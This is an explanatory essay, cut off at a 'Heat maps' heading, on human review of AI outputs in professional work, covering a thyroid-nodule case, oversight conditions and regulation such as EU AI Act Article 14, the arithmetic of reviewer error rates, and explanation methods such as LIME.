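# Human-in-the-Loop AI in Professional Work: Causability, Explainability and Informed Judgment

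## Why a professional signs for what an AI system produces

In human-in-the-loop AI, a person must review or decide before an AI system's output takes effect. In professional work, that person is usually someone who could lose a licence, such as a doctor, lawyer, auditor or engineer. The system proposes a diagnosis or drafts a contract, and the professional reviews the result and issues it under her name. This is one form of human oversight, the wider term for supervision of an AI system by people with authority to influence its operation or effects.

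In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the medical journal The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The researchers think this is a flawed solution that shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

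### The thyroid nodule

An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule, a small lump, which she judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for malignancy. She can accept the flag or override it by rejecting or changing the tool's output, and either choice may turn out badly.

Suppose she accepts, and the nodule is a cyst. The patient may then face repeat imaging, a fine-needle aspiration (a biopsy that draws out cells through a thin needle), a laboratory result that may be inconclusive, and possibly unnecessary surgery. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* describes these as consequences of catching cancers with too little regard for false alarms. Even a correct alarm does not always help the patient. Most nodules are benign and many thyroid cancers are indolent, meaning that they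 grow slowly or hardly at all, so ENT & Audiology News, presenting a 2026 British consensus statement, places avoiding overtreatment alongside detecting the cancers that matter.

Suppose instead that the endocrinologist overrides the tool. She must then document her reasons, reassure a patient who may have heard the word "suspicious", and justify not ordering a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient suffers from a late diagnosis and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay, with a file showing that she set a warning aside. A needless biopsy would have hurt only the patient, and it would have looked like caution.

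To judge how much the flag should change her mind, she needs the tool's two error rates and a fair idea of her own, and the words "highly suspicious" include none of these. As an invented example, if 2% of the nodules she takes for cysts are malignant, and the tool flags 90% of malignant nodules and 20% of benign ones, then out of 1,000 nodules it would flag 18 of the 20 cancers and 196 of the 980 benign ones. About 8% of the flagged nodules would be cancers (18 out of 214), provided the tool's errors are independent of hers. The flag roughly quadruples the risk, but the nodule is still very probably a cyst. Whether an 8% risk warrants a needle biopsy depends on the patient.

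A radiologist and an AI system may disagree about a thyroid nodule because of a small visual detail. Radiologists grade nodules with scoring systems such as ACR TI-RADS, which use a handful of visible features to assign a risk category and a threshold for biopsy. Bright specks inside a nodule may be tiny calcium deposits, which raise the suspicion of cancer, or harmless colloid. According to *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment*, even slight differences in how a person and an AI system classify such features can change the category.

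She cannot assume that she reads a scan better than the tool does. *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS* points out that ultrasound diagnosis depends heavily on the examiner's experience and that examiners differ considerably over the suspicious features. Cipriano (2026), in *AI tools expand in thyroid cancer diagnosis*, counts six FDA-cleared AI platforms for thyroid ultrasound, with published performance similar to or better than that of less-experienced physicians. That comparison is of limited use to a specialist, who wants to know how the tool compares with her. *A Prospective Study on Challenges in the Management of Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* cites more relevant evidence from a system called ThyGPT, which raised radiologists' AUC from 0.805 to 0.908. (AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen malignant nodule as more suspicious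 than a randomly chosen benign one; guessing at random scores 0.5.) But *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* cautions that most of the promising results come from retrospective studies at single centres, so although she should take the tool's opinion seriously, she has only a rough idea of how much weight to give it.

### Scores and drafts

Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* describes AI as machines doing work that would ordinarily take human intelligence, mostly by finding patterns in data and using them to make predictions. Professionals now encounter two main kinds of AI.

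A predictive model gives each new case a score, such as a probability, or a label. Its developers train it on many past cases with known outcomes, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The thyroid tool is a predictive model, as are the risk scores that emergency departments use. Someone has also chosen the cut-off at which a probability becomes the label "suspicious", and that choice determines how many false alarms come with each cancer found.

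Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. It can then draft a letter, summarise a file or answer a question in fluent prose. That prose can be fluent and still false, because a model can cite a court decision that does not exist in the same tone it uses for a real one. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports that many law firms already use AI for tasks such as writing first drafts, summarising files and condensing long email chains.

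The two kinds need different checking. The thyroid flag is a single claim, which the endocrinologist can check against the image. A ten-page draft contains perhaps a hundred claims. A summary can also leave out something important, and the reviewer will only discover this by reading the full file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Some products cross the boundary. ThyGPT, for example, combines image analysis with a language interface. Agentic systems go further and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In an audit, the human in the loop may set that goal, provide information, and review actions or outputs at particular control points, according to *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator.

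Regulation of AI tools only loosely matches how much they need checking. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that diagnostic AI in radiology falls under the rules for medical devices, whereas emergency-department risk scores are often local products that no regulator has examined. The generative tools used in primary care are often unregulated general-purpose ones. In those last two settings, the clinician's approval may be the only outside check on the output.

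### Black boxes, correlation and cause

People call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. This can happen because a vendor keeps the workings secret. It can also happen when the workings are open to inspection, because they consist of millions of numbers, hardly any of which correspond to something a doctor has a name for. Disclosure solves only the first problem, so researchers have developed separate methods for showing which parts of an input contributed to an output.

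One can question a colleague, who may change her mind on hearing her own answer and will have to defend it if things go wrong. This is true even if colleagues are black boxes too, as some clinicians in the focus groups behind *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* more or less argued. They doubted that human decisions are necessarily more transparent or reliable than an AI system's. Their doubt is fair, and it counts against any claim that professionals always know why they decide as they do.

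The opacity matters because of *what* these systems learn. Training rewards any regularity that helps to predict the outcome, whether or not it has anything to do with what brings the outcome about. Imagine a hospital that sends its worrying cases to one particular scanner. Images from that scanner will contain more cancers, and a model trained on them can improve its score by picking up the scanner's characteristic grain. It will predict well until the hospital buys a new machine. Nobody has shown that the tool in the BMJ case does this, but *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance* reports that thyroid ultrasound AI is in fact susceptible to changes of vendor and device, and recommends local validation before full clinical use. (A plain difference in image quality could have the same effect. From the outside it is hard to tell which is at work.)

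A correlation can also mislead when the equipment has not changed. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines documented failures, including a cost-based risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. Spending partly reflects illness, since sick people cost more to treat, but it also depends on who gets care. If a health system spends less on one group than on others who are equally ill, a model that predicts cost will rank that group as healthier than it is, even if its cost predictions are very accurate.

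Correlation is often enough for forecasting under stable conditions. But the endocrinologist has to decide what to do for one patient, who may differ from the training cases in ways the model did not capture. She therefore needs some idea whether the flag depends on something in the tissue or on something that merely tended to accompany cancer in the training data.

### How much professionals use these systems

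The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024. The association's press release says that 81% "use" AI, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the better figure to use. Most of the self-reported use differs considerably from the thyroid case, with 39% of physicians using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 17% using it to assist with diagnosis.

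British general practitioners report less AI use. *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025), published by the Royal College of General Practitioners, found that 28% of more than 2,100 respondents used AI tools for work.

State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years. The most common use was legal research. The most popular tool was ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, named by 63% of users, compared with 30% for the leading specialist legal tool. There is no comparable percentage for auditors, but when the FRC published its guidance in March 2026, it described firms as adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace".

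### What the signature is for

Long before AI, professions used signatures to vouch for work that outsiders cannot check. A lender who cannot recount a company's stock relies on the auditor's report, and a tenant who cannot recalculate the load on a beam relies on the engineer's stamp. They rely on these because each certifies that someone with the relevant expertise has applied it to that particular piece of work.

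The signature also settles whom to hold responsible, and AI has, if anything, strengthened that function. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* says that a practitioner who signs off on a system's misdiagnosis carries the liability. It adds that following the recommendation does not by itself meet the legal standard of care, and that the notes should record why the practitioner agreed or disagreed. On that view, accepting the thyroid flag would not protect the endocrinologist either. This is a malpractice insurer's advice to its customers, not a statement of law, and *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* is more guarded. It says the physician *might* be held responsible, as the final decision maker who must verify the output, but hospitals that deploy unsafe tools and developers of flawed models may share the liability. Agyei's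 distinction between legal liability and professional accountability is useful here, because even if a court one day divides the damages among all three parties, the endocrinologist will still have to explain her decision to her patient, and perhaps to her licensing body.

The signature also matters to people who later rely on the report. A surgeon who reads "suspicious nodule, biopsy advised" over an endocrinologist's name assumes that the endocrinologist made the finding. If she wrote it because she looked again and changed her mind, the surgeon has the benefit of two opinions. If she just copied the AI system's output, he has only the system's opinion, and he cannot tell which of these happened.

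The case for a professional's signature should not rest on human accuracy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to studies in which AI systems alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people with access to the same systems, though many of those people had never used such tools before and the tasks covered only a small part of clinical work. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* reports on a study in which OpenAI's o1 models outperformed physicians on six clinical reasoning tasks. If accuracy were the only reason for the signature, such results would suggest leaving some decisions to AI. The physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome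 are responsibilities AI cannot take on, however accurate it becomes, according to a summary of their Annals of Internal Medicine article in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

That seems right about responsibility, but a person can own an outcome on paper without having had any real part in producing it. Suppose two endocrinologists both approve the biopsy. One has gone back to the image, found the specks that may have triggered the flag, and decided that she cannot rule out calcium. If she could have ruled it out, she would have overridden the flag. She has exercised informed judgment, because she can state the grounds for her decision and had the knowledge and power to decide otherwise. The other is a passive signatory, who would have approved whatever the system proposed. Their signatures look the same in the file. What must be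 true of the professional, the system and the conditions she works under for a signature to reflect informed judgment?

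## What a human in the loop must be able to do

Any answer has to start with the phrase "human in the loop" itself, because people use it for two quite different jobs.

### Teaching the model and checking its output

Sometimes the human is there to help the model learn. *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (Holzinger, 2021) builds on interactive machine learning, in which experts add their own knowledge to a model that also learns from data. It proposes software that reduces a complicated model to a single decision tree, a flow chart that a doctor can read. The doctor could ask why the model reached a result, or what it would have concluded if the cells in a tissue sample had been slightly bigger, and then feed corrections back. This is a plan for future interfaces, and Holzinger grants that a human in the loop helps only sometimes. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes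 a simpler method called active learning, in which an algorithm picks out the most uncertain or informative cases and radiologists label only those.

The other job is review, as when radiologists check and edit an AI-generated report before it enters the patient's record.

Labeling training data and reviewing a model's output carry different risks. If a radiologist mislabels one training image among 10,000, the model will hardly change, but if she approves a wrong report, a patient may get the wrong treatment. Correcting the report helps that patient, but it helps later patients only if someone collects the corrections and retrains the model. Signing a report implies that a doctor reviewed it, whereas a vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool had doctors in the loop when all they did was label images.

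### When the person acts

In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, distinguished three ways a person can supervise a working system. A human *in* the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human *on* the loop monitors the system's overall operation and steps in when something looks wrong. A human *in command* decides whether and when to use the system at all, considering its wider legal and social effects.

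The endocrinologist with the thyroid flag is in the loop, since nothing happens to the patient until she decides. A safety officer who notices that the tool has flagged twice as many nodules since the hospital changed scanners is on the loop. The hospital's management, which can withdraw the tool, is in command. The endocrinologist cannot do the safety officer's job because she cannot tell from a single nodule whether the tool is getting worse or the nodule is unusual.

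*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes "first-degree" overseers, who could have changed the initial decision, from "second-degree" overseers, who can only correct it afterwards, for instance by checking system logs. The passive signatory fits this scheme awkwardly. She counts as a first-degree overseer because she could have said no, even though every decision would have been the same without her.

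*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. The professional who signs off on the work does not fit neatly into any layer. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding on head CT scans. The radiologists who review its flags are part of the task, and the overseer is a senior radiologist who audits their diagnoses. In another example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report counts as a real-time overseer. Both descriptions seem right, because the radiologist uses the tool to do her work and also checks its output.

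### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions that a person must meet to do this. A professional can fail any one of them while meeting the other three, as the following invented cases show.

The first condition is causal power, the "power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". What is sufficient depends on the setting. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer whose software ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, do not count. A radiologist lacks causal power if she corrects an error in an AI-generated report without knowing that the software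 sent the uncorrected version to the surgeon as soon as the scan finished. She knows what is wrong, wants to fix it and does everything a careful doctor would do, but her correction has no effect.

In 2020, the British regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

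Epistemic access means having "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The person must know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She does not need perfect knowledge. For example, a lawyer might review an AI summary of 900 pages of contracts for a client that is buying a company. The seller has closed access to the originals, and the summary omits a clause that lets the largest customer leave after a sale. The lawyer would have recognised the problem if she had seen the clause, and she is free to reject the summary, but she has no reason to because she does not know that the clause is missing.

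Self-control means that the person can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues mention two things that can undermine it: severe sleep deprivation, and work so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep her mind on it. Cases where only self-control fails are hard to construct, because people who stop paying attention usually also stop knowing what is going on. But an auditor who has approved 300 correct entries in a row late at night might see that the next one is wrong, mean to reject it, and press the approve key out of habit.

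Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of others. An audit partner may see that an AI tool has passed a doubtful revenue figure, and have the power to question it, but let it through because he does not want to lose the client. The motive for failing to act can also be legitimate. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness by the AI system. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper.

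Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they think the other conditions already cover it, since a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. A professional licence does not by itself show that review will work, because it is good evidence that the endocrinologist can read an ultrasound image but no evidence that she knows when the tool fails.

The same working condition can affect several of the four requirements. A reviewer with a few seconds per warning may not have time to understand it, and if the option to override disappears before she can use it, she also loses causal power. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, threatens every requirement except causal power. A reviewer who expects to justify her decisions may look harder, but if she must file a report after each override and doubts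 that she can explain her reasons well, she may let a bad output pass.

### Does effectiveness equal responsibility plus good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." They define a person as morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of her situation, and self-control. These are three of their four conditions for effectiveness, and fitting intentions are the fourth, so the equation follows from their definitions. Whether it is informative depends on whether their definition of responsibility is a good one.

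The definition by Sterz and colleagues accounts for the audit partner, who was fully responsible for the figure he let through but useless as a check. It also explains why it is wrong to blame the radiologist whose corrections never reached the surgeon. A hospital can make her answerable for the report in her contract, but this does not give her the control she would need to be morally responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one, and liability is a separate matter. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of hospital discharge paperwork for newborns, found that responsibility, the capacity to verify and authority can be separated within an organisation. Professionals remained responsible for the final document after AI had taken over the drafting, but the knowledge they needed to check it was spread across bedside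 staff, families, other teams and records. A person who noticed a problem did not necessarily control the final decision.

The equation does worse when a person's ignorance is their own fault. Suppose the thyroid tool's instructions warn that it often mistakes cysts for cancers, and the endocrinologist has been meaning to read them for months. She approves a needless biopsy. She lacked epistemic access, so by the definition she was not morally responsible, though most people would blame her, and her licensing body probably would too. The obvious fix is to trace her responsibility back to when the instructions arrived. She knew then that she ought to read them and could have done so, which made her responsible for staying ignorant and therefore for the biopsy. This seems right to me ethically, but it breaks the equation, because she is now responsible and meant well, yet her oversight was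 still ineffective. The equation holds only if one assesses responsibility at the moment of review and ignores how the reviewer came to be in that position.

### The doctors' version of the list

In a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, the medical researchers van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen also give four conditions for meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) calls them epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

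Both lists have four conditions, but they overlap only in part. Knowledge corresponds to epistemic access, though Sterz and colleagues require knowledge of the whole situation, including the patient, and not just of the system. Authority and the ability to intervene are both parts of causal power, but it is useful to separate them because a doctor can have one without the other. A junior doctor's software may have an override button that her department head forbids her to press, and a consultant may have the authority to override software that has no such button. Only the medical list makes time a condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of many things that can undermine knowledge and causal power.

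The medical list has no equivalent of fitting intentions. That makes sense if its readers are hospitals, which can provide training, time, authority and a button, but not good intentions. The comment therefore calls on hospitals to build these conditions into every stage, from buying a system to retiring it, rather than rely on individual vigilance. This list is better for planning a clinic's workload, but it would not detect the problem with the audit partner, who met all four of its conditions and still let the figure through.

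### The arithmetic of review

Neither list specifies how much knowledge or time is enough. If a reviewer fails to reduce risk, one can always say afterwards that she must have known too little. Gaube and colleagues avoid this problem by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The following calculation shows what that standard requires, using illustrative numbers and treating all errors as equally serious.

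Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong results is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f.

In 1,000 cases with *e* = 5%, *h* = 40% and *f* = 2%, the AI system gets 50 wrong. The reviewer catches 20 of these and misses 30. She also overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which brings the total to 49 errors. If each review takes five minutes, she spends about 83 hours reducing the number of errors from 50 to 49.

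Review reduces errors only if the reviewer makes more right overrides than wrong ones, and in this example she made 20 right and 19 wrong. The condition holds when *f* is below *h·e*/(1 − *e*), which is about 2.1% here.

A better AI system makes her task harder. If its error rate falls to 1%, the limit on *f* falls to about 0.4%. In 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who carries on as before would catch 4 of the 10 errors and add about 20 of her own, leaving about 26 errors instead of 10. Her skill is the same, but she now reviews far more correct outputs for each wrong one, so she has more chances to introduce errors.

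The result changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose every error she catches is a missed cancer, every error she adds is a needless biopsy, and a missed cancer is ten times as bad. Then the limit on *f* in the original example rises from 2.1% to about 21%, and a suspicious reviewer is well worth having. So a reviewer's override rate alone doesn't show whether she overrides too often.

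### Spotting errors and being suspicious

A reviewer may catch more errors because she is better at recognising them or because she rejects more outputs overall, including correct ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

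A reviewer can be modeled as forming an impression of how wrong each output looks. Wrong outputs tend to look worse than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the groups are. In the basic model, set out in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her *threshold*, or response bias, is how bad an output must look before she overrides it. The best threshold depends on how serious it is to accept a wrong output or override a correct one, and on how often outputs are wrong.

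The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of about 1.8. If her sensitivity stays the same and only her threshold moves, the model gives these results for an AI error rate of 5%:

| Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (approves everything) | 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 44 |
| 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 60% | 6% | 78 |

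So telling her to be more critical could make matters worse, even though she would catch more of the AI system's errors. If all errors are equally serious, she cannot get her total much below 44 by changing her threshold. If her sensitivity rose to 3, she would make about 21 errors at the best threshold. Raising her sensitivity would take better epistemic access, meaning better evidence or training.

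*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports the same pattern in its model of people taking AI advice. Accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI system is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI system, do not show whether a tool's design has shifted its users' threshold. Two groups of doctors could be equally accurate while one misses cancers and the other orders needless biopsies. Measuring the catch rates of real professionals requires experiments.

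### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14 Human Oversight* applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the provider must either build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. Sterz and colleagues match them to their own conditions as follows:

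| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
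| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop | Causal power, self-control |

The provider must enable these measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs all of them. Article 14 also makes review possible without requiring anyone to review a particular output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

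Sterz and colleagues point out that little in the Act corresponds to fitting intentions. Article 14(4) also does not mention the system's input, which a reviewer may need to understand as much as its output. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) add in *Better together?* that the Act lacks provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to notify, and simply tell overseers that automation bias exists. They also worry that providers will overcorrect by encouraging people to distrust sound outputs, though they note that overcorrecting may fit the Act's aim of reducing risk better than undercorrecting does. This holds only where missed errors are much worse than needless overrides.

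An inspector could assess compliance using a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received training and whether there is a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this with an empirical test, in which researchers observe whether overseers detect faulty outputs and override them accurately. The test is expensive, and its results may not carry over to other workplaces. But a checklist cannot establish *h* or *f*, and both are needed to know whether the review removes more errors than it adds.

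VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises the duties of deployers under Article 26. They must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and implement the oversight measures. They must also ensure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, takes these duties to mean that a hospital's overseers need the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate the system.

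These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The delay leaves a gap for medical devices because, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no specific human oversight requirement. In February 2026, VDE reported that EN 18229-1, the European standard meant to guide providers on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still under development.

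### When a human's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Laux explains that if any human involvement took a decision outside Article 22, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone approve the decision without reviewing it. EU data protection authorities therefore said in their guidelines that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

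The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score was produced, and the agency, which did know, would not count as having made a decision. It is uncertain whether courts would say the same of a diagnostic flag that doctors almost always follow, but the reasoning depends on how much weight the output carries in practice, which a doctor's signature does not reduce.

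The EDPS reaches a similar position without offering a legal interpretation. It calls oversight *meaningful* when the human's active involvement improves the decisions and is not just a formality, and *effective* when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the rating, an arrangement some researchers call "quasi-automation". Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it operated on its own and to organise oversight accordingly.

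Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and engineers, to use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and requires that the professional's own intellectual work prevail. Professionals must also tell clients, in clear and simple language, about the AI systems they use. In healthcare, Article 7 allows AI to support diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to the medical professional. The law sets no test for whose intellectual work prevailed. Time spent is a poor measure, since a lawyer may take an hour to read a contract that an AI system drafted in seconds and still leave every judgment in it to the system.

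## What an explanation of an AI output shows

An AI tool can attach an explanation to its output, such as a coloured map over the thyroid image, a list of features with weights, or a few sentences of reasons. These explanations describe the tool and give only indirect information about the nodule.

*Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) defines explainability as a technical property of a system. An explanation in this sense highlights the parts of the input representation and of the model that contributed to a prediction, or to the model's accuracy on its training data. The paper adds that it "does not refer to an explicit human model". A human model here is something like a doctor's understanding that some cancers deposit calcium, which shows up as bright specks. A method could meet the definition by listing the coordinates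 of 400 influential pixels, even if no doctor could interpret the list. The paper uses a separate term, causability, for how far an explanation gives an expert causal understanding.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them. *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) calls this the ante-hoc approach and gives decision trees, rule-based models and linear approximations as examples. A thyroid tool of this kind might flag any solid nodule with bright specks, and any other nodule that is taller than it is wide. The endocrinologist could trace a flag to one of these rules and predict what the tool would do with her next patient. Because the rules she reads are the model itself, they cannot misreport how it works.

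Post-hoc methods extract an explanation from an existing system, usually a black box. Some are model-agnostic, meaning that they only compare inputs with outputs, while others use the model's internal workings. Most of the methods doctors encounter are also local, so they explain one prediction, not the model's overall behaviour.

Using only readable models is not always practical. Holzinger and colleagues say that the best-performing methods are often the least transparent, but they also cite work by Caruana and colleagues, who trained readable models on records of hundreds of thousands of patients and matched the accuracy of the best unreadable ones. Patient records contain named attributes, such as age and blood pressure, whereas an ultrasound image contains only pixels. A developer could train a neural network to detect the specks and pass "specks: yes" to a decision tree. The doctor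 could then read the tree but not the reason for the "yes", which illustrates why Combi and colleagues call the line between the two approaches "sometimes subtle". A readable model can also be too large to understand, since nobody can follow a weighted sum of a thousand features, even if each weight can be inspected.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used post-hoc method. LIME builds a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to the case being explained.

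For the thyroid image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the tool on every copy. Then it fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per patch, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

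L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f(z) is the tool's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are still visible. Each copy has a weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), which shrinks as its distance D from the original image x grows, at a rate set by σ. L therefore measures how poorly the surrogate matches the tool near x. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of patches the surrogate can use, at ten in one of the paper's examples.

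As an invented example, suppose that only two patches matter, the bright specks and the nodule's edge, and that greying out a patch halves a copy's importance. LIME tries all four combinations:

| Specks | Edge | Tool's output | Importance of copy | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
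| Grey | Grey | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The best fit is g = 0.17 + 0.50 × specks + 0.20 × edge, where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if not. The endocrinologist would learn that the specks contributed most to the flag and the edge less.

The surrogate is only 0.03 off for the real image, but 0.13 off for the copy with both patches grey, which counted least in the fitting. It also misrepresents how the tool uses the edge. Greying out the edge lowers the tool's output from 0.90 to 0.60 when the specks are visible, but makes no difference when the specks are grey. A weighted sum of the two patches cannot express this dependence. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing this to the user.

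Real thyroid images don't contain grey squares, so the tool's outputs for the altered copies may reveal little about how it handles real ones. With 50 patches, there are also far too many combinations to try, so LIME samples them at random, and two runs on the same image can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method "fairly robust" to this. Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) are less confident in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, and list several later variants that try to make LIME more stable. A hospital could check how much the weights vary by running LIME twice on the same image.

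An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough for them to know which features had been used. They trained classifiers to sort product reviews into positive and negative using at most ten features per review, and LIME recovered over 90% of the features that the classifiers had used. A black box cannot be checked this way, because the features it used are not known.

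### Heat maps

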